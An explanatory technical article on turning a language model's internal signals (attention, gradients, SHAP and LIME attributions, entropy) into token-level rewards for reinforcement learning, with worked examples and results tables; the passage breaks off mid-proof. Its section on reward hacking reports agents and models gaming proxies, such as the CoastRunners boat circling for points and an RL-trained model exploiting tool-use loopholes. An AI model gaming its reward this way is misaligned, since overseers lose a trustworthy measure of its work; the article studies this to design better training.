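# Using a language model's internal signals as rewards in reinforcement learning, and how those signals are gamed

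## Background on token-level rewards and the signals inside a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Large language models go through it late in training, after they have learned to predict text. The model usually receives only one score for a whole answer, which may be thousands of words long, so it has little information to learn from. Researchers have tried to get more information from each answer by using internal signals. These are numbers computed from the network's own workings, such as how strongly it attended to a word or how confidently it predicted the next one, rather than from an outside judgement of the text. They could guide training in finer detail with little extra computation, but training may push the numbers up without improving the answers.

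### How a language model writes, and how reinforcement learning changes it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Meta's Llama 3). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

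Here $s$ is the text so far, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. The software draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms, with the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the language model as the policy. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from sampling from the policy.

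Earlier stages of training provide a correct next token at every position, whereas reinforcement learning provides only a score for the finished text. For some years, that score came mostly from a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimising the language model against the reward model's scores.

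OpenAI followed this recipe for InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The reward model was a language model without its final layer, refitted to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. For each pair in which labellers preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training minimised

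$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of two points between two answers therefore amounts to a predicted 88% chance that a labeller prefers the higher one. Because the reward model is a full language model, it has attention weights and hidden states of its own. The recipe throws all of that away and keeps the one number.

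OpenAI then trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO estimates an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the result was than a baseline. It raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go. The baseline comes from a value network, which predicts future reward from a partial answer. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty at every token, proportional to the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that token to the starting model's. The standard method has therefore included a token-level signal computed from output probabilities since 2022, although this signal is used to keep the policy close to the starting model, not to identify good tokens.

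In mathematics and programming, a simpler system called a verifier can assign the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the key and 0 otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its model DeepSeek-R1 that training on such rewards could produce long chains of reasoning. Reward models are still used for style and for preferences that no program can check.

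### One advantage for a whole answer

PPO's value network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. It is also hard to train well: as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, the reward usually arrives only at the last token, while the value network has to be accurate at every token before it. That paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value network. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one question and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

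$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $d$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model samples four answers to the question "What is 17 × 6?" (DeepSeek sampled 64 per question), and the verifier gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the population standard deviation is also 0.5.

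| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, total 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, total 92 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 17 + 6 = 23 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, total 102 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The second answer gets both multiplications right and only the addition wrong, yet the update penalizes the correct "42" as much as the wrong "92". In the first answer, the update makes the same "42" more likely. The fourth answer contains a false step, "7 × 6 = 48", but still reaches 102, so the update makes that step more likely.

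The size of an answer's advantage depends on how the other answers to the same question scored. If only one of the four had been right, it would have received +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the question.

This method is crude, but it works. Sound steps appear in both right and wrong answers, so the updates to them partly cancel over many samples, while tokens associated with success gradually become more likely. The updates are noisy. Yang and colleagues nonetheless describe methods without a value network as the default in language-model training by mid-2026, because sampling more answers takes few resources compared with keeping a second large network in memory. They still see a case for value networks when chains of reasoning are long.

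### Credit assignment and the hope behind dense rewards

The credit assignment problem is deciding which tokens deserve credit or blame for the final score, and it gets harder as the output gets longer. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), an answer to a school-level word problem takes around 500 tokens, while hard competition mathematics can take more than 30,000. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models that act as agents write still more. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task and received a single pass or fail at the end.

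Zhang defines a token's credit as the difference in average reward between two sets of continuations, one that the policy writes after that token and one that it writes after a replacement, with everything before the token held fixed. If continuations from "7 × 6 = 48" end correctly 30% of the time and continuations from "7 × 6 = 42" end correctly 95% of the time, the credit of "48" measured against "42" is −0.65. A token has no single true credit, because the number depends on which replacement is chosen and which policy writes the continuations.

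Researchers can estimate this quantity directly. VinePPO does so by restarting generation from points inside an answer and sampling continuations from each, which requires a lot of extra generation. Other researchers train process reward models to score every reasoning step, which requires step-by-step labels from human annotators or an automatic substitute. An internal signal is appealing because the network has already computed it while writing or scoring the answer, or can produce it with a little more computation. If the signal tracks credit even roughly, it could turn a sparse reward (one score at the end) into a dense one (a score at each token or step), and the policy might learn more from each sample.

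Zhang classes learned critics and step scorers as proxies until someone has checked them against actual continuations, and the same caution applies to a number taken from attention or entropy. Yang and colleagues observe another problem, which is that every component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit. They also observe that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom.

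### What there is to read inside a network

The model computes attention weights first. At each layer, for each token, a component called an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each. When the model writes "102", one head might put 0.45 on "42", 0.40 on "60" and 0.15 on the other tokens.

A hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand long, that a layer produces for one token. It contains what the network has computed up to that point. The hidden state at "48" might differ from the one at "42" in a way that reflects the arithmetic error, even though the text that follows does not mention the error.

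Researchers read hidden states with probes. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum passed through $\sigma$. Researchers fit it to hidden states from answers already marked right or wrong. On new answers, it might output 0.9 after "7 × 6 = 42" and 0.3 after "7 × 6 = 48".

A gradient measures how much some output, such as the reward model's score, would change if the numbers representing a token moved slightly. A common summary multiplies each number in the token's representation by its gradient and adds the products. With a representation of (2, −1) and a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the result is 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. One backward pass through the network gives such a figure for every token.

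Output probabilities are the softmax values themselves, and entropy condenses them into one number for how spread out they are:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid s_t)\,\log \pi(v \mid s_t)$$

If the policy puts 0.99 on "42" and 0.01 on "48", the entropy is about 0.06. If it puts 0.5 on each, the entropy is 0.69. Entropy takes the least computation of any of the signals, but it is easy to misread. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* that entropy can be high at a stylistic choice, such as between "so" and "thus", that has little effect on whether the answer is right.

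### Two questions that sort the methods

Methods differ in which model's internal signals they use. Some use the reward model's, as *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) does. Others use the policy's own, as any method based on the policy's current entropy must. A method can also use a frozen copy, a saved version of a model whose weights stay fixed during training. For example, the InstructGPT penalty compared the policy's probabilities with those of the starting model.

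Whether the signal comes from a fixed model or from the policy itself matters because training changes the policy. A fixed reward model or a frozen copy of the policy gives the same text the same score throughout training, so the policy can raise its score only by writing different text. When the signal comes from the policy itself, each update changes both the answers and how they are scored, so the score can rise even for text that has not changed.

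A training method can use an internal signal to divide an existing reward among tokens. If a reward model gives a four-token answer a score of 2.0, the method might assign the tokens 0.2, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4, which still add up to 2.0. The method can also use the signal to reweight the advantage, so that a correct answer's +1 becomes +0.5 on filler and +2 on a decisive number. If the weights are never negative, a wrong answer's negative advantage cannot become positive on any token.

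A bonus is different, because it adds something the outside judge did not award. Li and colleagues describe an earlier rule of this type, which adds a multiple of the token's entropy to the advantage:

$$\tilde{A}_t = A + \min\big(\alpha H_t,\ |A|/\kappa\big)$$

With $A = -1$ and $\kappa = 2$, an entropy term of 0.3 raises the token's advantage to −0.7. The bonus is capped at $|A|/\kappa$, here 0.5, so it can't make a negative advantage positive. Adding a bonus to the reward itself is a form of reward shaping, which can change which policy is best unless it takes a special form called potential-based shaping.

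Finally, the signal can replace the external reward entirely. For example, training can reward the policy for confidence, measured by how concentrated its output probabilities are, without using an answer key. Nothing outside the network then distinguishes a confident right answer from a confident wrong one.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In the standard example, OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than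 human players without finishing the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping. The points were meant to help the agent reach the finish, but they made circling the best policy.

Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain how this happens in language models. Early in training, a high score correlates with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

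In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a proxy reward as hackable with respect to the true reward if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. By this definition, practically any internal signal is hackable. They acknowledge that the definition is strict, since a proxy counts as hackable if some improvement on it could lower the true reward, whether or not training would lead there. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold, under which hacking occurs when the optimised policy has lower true reward than the policy it started from.

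Verifiers have the same problem. Wang and colleagues note that a check on the final answer ignores the steps, which is why a solution with "7 × 6 = 48, total 102" earned full marks. Some evidence suggests that training can make exploitation more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one model family under one protocol, so it is only suggestive.

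An experimenter cannot detect any of this from the measured reward alone, because it keeps rising. Drawing on earlier experiments, Skalse and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which the proxy and true rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. To detect this divergence, an experimenter needs a measure of success that training did not optimise. If a model is trained on mathematics problems using only an internal signal, a withheld answer key is enough.

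## Dividing a reward model's score among the tokens it depended on

Standard training uses only a reward model's final score, but researchers have tried to work out which words raised or lowered it. They use the model's attention weights, its gradients, and its scores for copies of the answer with words removed. All of these methods keep the reward model frozen.

### Attention Based Credit

The cheapest method uses weights that the reward model has already computed. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it Attention Based Credit. The reward model computes its score from the final token's representation, so that token's attention weights in the last layer give some idea of where the information behind the score came from. The method averages those weights over the attention heads, discards the ones on the prompt and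 rescales the rest to add up to 1. If $\alpha_t$ is the resulting weight on token $t$ and $r$ is the score for the whole answer, the token's reward is

$$r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\,r + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,r$$

where $T$ is the last token and $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 there and 0 everywhere else. The mixing weight $\beta$ runs from 0, which is standard training, to 1, which divides the entire score by attention.

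Suppose a reward model gives the four-token answer "A deeply moving film" a score of 0.8, with attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Half of the score is divided in proportion to attention, so the tokens receive 0.04, 0.08, 0.24 and 0.04. The other half goes to "film" because it is the last token, which raises its reward to 0.44. The four rewards still add up to 0.8.

Dividing the score leaves the total reward unchanged but gives PPO feedback sooner. PPO estimates a token's advantage by combining the rewards that arrive after it with the value network's predictions, and the further away a reward is, the more the estimate relies on those predictions. The estimate therefore relies on them less when a reward arrives at "moving" than when it arrives 100 tokens later. In their dialogue experiment, Chan and colleagues found that dividing the score greatly reduced the value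 network's error.

They compared attention shares with the usual single reward and with equal shares for every token, keeping the total reward per answer the same. GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered requests from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. The table gives the average reward over training, with 95% confidence intervals.

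| Task | Single reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Using attention to divide the reward clearly helped on film reviews, where the policy reached the single-reward policy's best level in fewer than half the steps. On summaries, the intervals overlap. On dialogue, dividing the reward equally produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so much of the benefit there seems to come from spreading the reward out at all, rather than from identifying which tokens matter.

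A test with longer film reviews supports this. As Chan and colleagues raised the required length from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, training on the single reward became unstable and often lost a good policy it had found. Training stayed stable with every method that spread the reward across tokens, including dividing it equally.

These figures are all scores from the reward model, which the policies were trained to raise. As an outside check, Chan and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges pairs of answers. The judge preferred the dialogue policy trained with attention shares to the one trained on the single reward 69.3% of the time. That comparison left out the equal-shares policy, so it can't show how much of the preference is due to attention. They also warn that making a reward model easier to optimise might make its flaws easier to exploit. They saw no sign of this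 but did not explore it fully.

The policy and the reward model must also split text into tokens the same way, which rules out many publicly available reward models.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

Attention Based Credit assumes that tokens with more attention mattered more to the score. Jain and Wallace had already disputed that kind of assumption in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which studied text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models. The attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different weights could be substituted without changing the prediction. If several sets of weights lead to the same output, it is hard to claim that any one of them explains it.

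Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the claim depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must cover the whole network rather than the attention weights alone. They trained networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. The new weights did worse than the originals in a simple diagnostic model, so the originals did carry some information about which words mattered.

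Attention can be useful for training without fully explaining the score, as long as it directs credit to useful tokens more reliably than equal shares would. The film-review result is some evidence that it can. Chan and colleagues also argue that dividing the score this way leaves the best policy unchanged, which would make a poor division less harmful.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises more specific objections. Attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a reward of the same sign, however bad some of them are. Also, by the last layer, earlier layers have moved information between tokens, so heavy attention on a token may reflect what has collected there rather than the word itself. In one of the paper's examples, a film review calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but praises "a deeply powerful and moving story". Attention Based Credit gives a large part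 of the reward to the final full stop and almost nothing to the important words before it.

### Hiding words with SHAP and LIME

A more direct way to find out whether a score depended on a word is to hide the word and score the text again. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, do this with SHAP and LIME, two general tools for explaining a model's predictions. Both tools score copies of the answer in which some tokens are masked, then fit an additive formula to the results:

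$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is visible and 0 if it is masked, and $\phi_i$ is the token's estimated contribution. LIME and SHAP weight the masked copies differently in the fit. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. SHAP chooses the weights so that $\phi_i$ equals the token's Shapley value, which is its share under a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. This value is the change in the score when token $i$ is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the tokens one at a time.

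Koo and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I like apples" and made-up rewards.

| Visible tokens | Reward |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

Three tokens can be added in six orders. "Like" comes first in two of them and raises the score by 0.5 each time. It follows only "I" in one order, adding 0.6, and only "apples" in another, adding 0.5. In the other two it comes last and adds 0.8 each time. The average is 3.7/6, or about 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.32 for "I" and 1.17 for "apples", and the three unrounded values add up to exactly 2.1. Removing one word at a time from the full sentence would give 0.4 for "I", 0.8 for "like" and 1.2 for "apples". These add up to 2.4 because the effect of each word depends on which others are present.

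Koo and colleagues put these values through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, and then multiply the shares by the score to get the rewards. In the example the shares are 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50, so the rewards are 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. This gives up one of SHAP's advantages over attention, because a word that lowered the score still gets a small positive share of a positive reward.

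The last step is to combine the SHAP, LIME and attention shares with the single reward at the end, using weights that add up to 1. Koo and colleagues chose the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of the weights already tried and uses it to pick the next set. In each of 25 trials, they trained the policy on 80 samples with one set of weights, then measured the average reward on validation data. They then used the best weights for a full training run.

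The experiments trained the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues (HH-RLHF) and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, another dialogue dataset. The table shows each trained policy's average reward-model score on test prompts, and how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Token rewards | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate |
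|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single reward) | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP, weight set by hand | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME, weight set by hand | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and attention, tuned | 6.47 | 56.9% | 4.48 | 51.1% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

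On HH-RLHF, the test reward rises from 5.94 with a single undivided reward to 6.24 with attention and 6.58 with SHAP and LIME together. Combining all three gives 5.74, which is worse than not dividing the reward. The drop probably comes from a poor search, since it could have matched SHAP plus LIME by setting attention's weight to zero. Koo and colleagues also think the larger search space needed more than 25 trials.

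A higher reward also did not always mean a higher win rate with the judge. On HH-RLHF, SHAP alone had a slightly lower reward than the single-reward method but a higher win rate. On UltraFeedback, SHAP with attention had the second-highest reward and the lowest win rate. The table has no error bars, and all the UltraFeedback rewards are within 0.17 of each other, so I put little weight on the exact ranking.

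### Shapley values for phrases

SCAR, which Cao and colleagues propose as an alternative to attention, keeps the sign of each contribution. In their film-review example, the whole answer scores about 10. The word "moving" receives +4.0, and each word of "disturbing to sit through" receives a negative reward.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they need a score for every subset of the tokens, and a 20-token answer has more than a million subsets. SCAR reduces this by dividing longer answers into larger units, either phrases found with a grammatical parser or whole sentences. It also replaces Shapley values with Owen values, a variant that tries subsets only within a unit's own group and adds or removes the other groups whole. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of the number of units. The policy receives each phrase's value at the phrase's last token,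 and a mixing weight keeps part of the single reward at the end of the answer, as in Attention Based Credit.

On the summarisation task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours when the score was divided among single tokens and 7 when it was divided among phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards, although Cao and colleagues could run each only once. Per GPU-hour, the phrase version earned more reward than attention shares did, and the token version earned less.

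*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis proposal by one of SCAR's developers, lists the test rewards for all the methods. On film reviews, SCAR reached 9.27, compared with 8.48 for attention shares and 6.86 for the single reward. On summaries, the figures were 4.35, 2.85 and 1.60, in the same order. On HH-RLHF, SCAR again came first with 7.31, but attention shares did worse than the single reward, unlike in the two earlier experiments.

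| HH-RLHF experiment | Single reward | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, average over training | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Koo and colleagues, test set | 5.94 | – | 6.24 |
| Cao and colleagues, test set | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 |

All three groups trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model with PPO against the same 3-billion-parameter reward model. Different measures may explain part of the conflict, since an average over training favours methods that learn quickly, but they don't explain the gap between the two test-set results. The single-reward policy in the SCAR experiment outscored every attention-trained policy in the table, so the apparent benefit of attention may depend on how well the researchers trained the baseline.

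Cao and colleagues also used language models as judges. On summaries, the judge preferred SCAR to the single reward 61.2% of the time and to attention shares 60.3% of the time. These rates are so close that the judge would probably rate the attention-trained and single-reward summaries about equally, even though the reward model scored them 2.85 and 1.60. On HH-RLHF, SCAR's win rates were lower, at 56.3% against the single reward and 54.9% against attention shares.

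SCAR replaces missing phrases with blank spaces, so it also depends on the reward model giving sensible scores to text with gaps. Reward models learn from complete answers, so a low score for a sentence with a gap may partly reflect the gap itself. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit rule-based rewards that check only a final answer, as in mathematics.

### Estimating the effect of a null token from a gradient

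For mathematics, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They define a token's influence as the change in the score when a null token, one with little meaning of its own, takes its place:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

$E$ is the list of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's input, and $E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}$ is the same list with the null token's embedding in position $i$. Calculating this exactly takes a separate scoring for every token. Wu and colleagues estimate it from the gradient instead, which needs only one backward pass:

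$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

Suppose a token's embedding is (2, −1), the null token's is (0.5, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1). The difference between the embeddings is (1.5, −1), so the estimate is 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two embeddings, which may be wrong when they are this far apart. The researchers ran ablations, which vary one part of the method at a time, but didn't compare the estimate with the change in score from actually replacing the token.

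The method then turns influence into a reward. If $R_s$ is the score of step $s$, token $i$ in that step receives

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s}|I_j|}$$

with $\eta$ set to 0.5. For a four-token step with a score of 0.8 and influence shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, the rewards are 0.84, 0.88, 1.04 and 0.84. They add up to 3.6, whereas Attention Based Credit would have divided 0.8. Every token gets the full step score plus a share of a bonus, so this isn't strictly a division.

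Wu and colleagues add the result to GRPO's advantage. If the step "7 × 6 = 42" appears in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 and receives those four rewards, its tokens have final advantages between −0.16 and +0.04. The correct step is barely penalized, which is the goal of finer credit assignment. But the same addition would also protect a faulty step if the process reward model mistakenly gave it a high score.

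On AIME 2024, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 28.8% with ordinary GRPO to 40.3%. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct from 70.1% to 75.0%. The version of the paper in the CVPR proceedings reports convergence about four times as fast, and the October 2026 revision reports 3–4 times fewer training steps to reach GRPO's best accuracy. Step counts exclude the time spent running the process reward model, which ordinary GRPO doesn't need.

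Some of the gain comes from having that extra model. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 48.0% with the verifier's reward alone, 50.6% when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8% with the token-level bonus. The bonus accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points. Its benefit depends on the choice of null token. The padding token gave 53.8%, an embedding of all zeros gave 51.4%, and the end-of-turn token gave 50.3%, slightly less than using no token-level bonus. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-turn token is a poor choice because it signals that a response is complete, which affects the reward model's judgment.

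The method also differs between the two versions of the paper. In Wu and colleagues' conference version, the bonus depends on a softmax of the signed influence, not on its size, and the weight on token rewards is ten times smaller for models that reason briefly. Yet the main benchmark scores are identical in both versions. Both contain an ablation with results of 52.6% and 53.8%, but the conference version describes it as comparing two gradient estimates, while the revision describes it as comparing signed and unsigned influence. It is therefore unclear which formula produced the published gains.

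*Grad2Reward* (2026) applies a similar idea to open-ended writing, with a language model as the judge. It multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's decision by each token's embedding, then uses a softmax to divide the reward among the tokens. Multiplying by the embedding alone is equivalent to using an all-zero null token, which kept only 0.8 of the 3.2 points in Wu and colleagues' test. The choice of null token may matter less in *Grad2Reward*, because its tasks and reward models are different.

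### Computing costs and the choice of comparison

The methods differ greatly in how much reward-model computation they require. The last column gives rough figures for a 200-token answer that a parser divides into 40 phrases.

| Method | Extra work | For 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention shares | Almost none | Almost none |
| Exact Shapley values | One scoring per subset of tokens | About 10⁶⁰ scorings |
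| Owen values for tokens | Grows with the square of the number of tokens | Around 40,000 scorings |
| Owen values for phrases | Grows with the square of the number of phrases | Around 1,600 scorings |
| Replacing each token in turn | One scoring per token | 200 scorings |
| Gradient estimate | One forward and one backward pass per score | The same |

More computation gives a more accurate account of what the reward model's score depended on, but training requires slightly different information. Replacing a word with a mask, blank or padding token measures the effect of removing it, whereas the policy always chooses between words. Removing "moving" from "A deeply moving film" might lower the score a lot, but if the policy would otherwise have written "touching", making "moving" more likely gains almost nothing.

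*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* addresses this by combining the reward gradient with the direction in which a GRPO update would shift probability among the competing tokens. This gives each position a number $d_t$, from which the method computes a weight:

$$w_t = T\,\text{softmax}_t(A\,d_t/\tau)$$

$A$ is the answer's advantage, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. The weights average 1, and the largest go to the positions where the update should raise the reward most. This weighting is closer to the definition of credit in Zhang's survey, which compares a token with a replacement, but it is still a local estimate for the answer as written and uses no new continuations.

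## When token-level rewards leave the best policy unchanged

A policy trained on token rewards might learn to collect those rewards rather than earn a high score for the whole answer. Chan et al., Koo et al. and Cao et al. all argue that their ways of dividing the score among tokens avoid this, because the policy that is best under the divided reward is also best under the original one. All three cite a theorem from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Their conclusion is right under certain conditions, but it follows from a simpler argument than the theorem.

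### The potential-based shaping theorem

Extra rewards meant to help can easily backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a slide presentation of the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever and collect more points than it would by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whose experiment failed in this way. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards its goal but did not punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

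Ng and colleagues worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. The extra reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$ is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A reward that arrives $k$ steps later counts $\gamma^k$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so delay makes no difference when $\gamma = 1$. By the theorem, the same policies are best with and without the extra reward. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other extra reward of this kind may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

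In the bicycle example, the potential could rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns an extra 3 and a step back loses an extra 3, so going back and forth loses 2 points overall, as it did originally.

The theorem works because the potentials cancel. Take $\gamma = 1$ and an answer of $N$ tokens, where $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_N$ is the finished text. The extra rewards add up to

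$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_{N-1})] = \Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does the same calculation with discounting:

$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Here $U$ is the original total reward and $U_\Phi$ is the total with shaping. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it can't favour one answer over another. The final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ does depend on the answer, so Grześ requires it to be zero. For example, if a three-token answer has potentials of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0, its extra rewards are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.7, which add up to zero.

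Grześ shows that shaping can change the best policy when final states have nonzero potentials. Suppose an agent chooses between an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and one with a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. If the current state has a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are $100 + 10\gamma$ and $1000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the worthless ending whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99. Leaving out the last shaping reward doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the endings may have unequal potentials too.

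This condition always matters for language models, because every finished answer is a different final state. If training cuts answers off at a maximum length, each cut-off answer is also a final state, so its potential must be zero.

### Testing the proof for Attention Based Credit

Chan and colleagues' proof concerns a version of their method that keeps the original score $r$ at the end and adds $\alpha_t r$ at each token, where $\alpha_t$ is the token's share of the attention. They propose the potential

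$$\Phi(s_t) = r\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i$$

A potential has to be a function of the current state, which here is the text so far. Consecutive potentials differ by $\alpha_t r$, as the theorem seems to require, but both $r$ and the attention shares come from the finished answer.

Suppose the policy has written "A deeply". If it continues to "A deeply moving film", which scores 0.8 and has attention shares of 0.1 and 0.2 on the first two words, the potential after "A deeply" is 0.24. If it continues to "A deeply boring film", which scores −0.8 and has shares of 0.1 and 0.1, the potential at the same point is −0.16, so the potential of the same state depends on which words come next.

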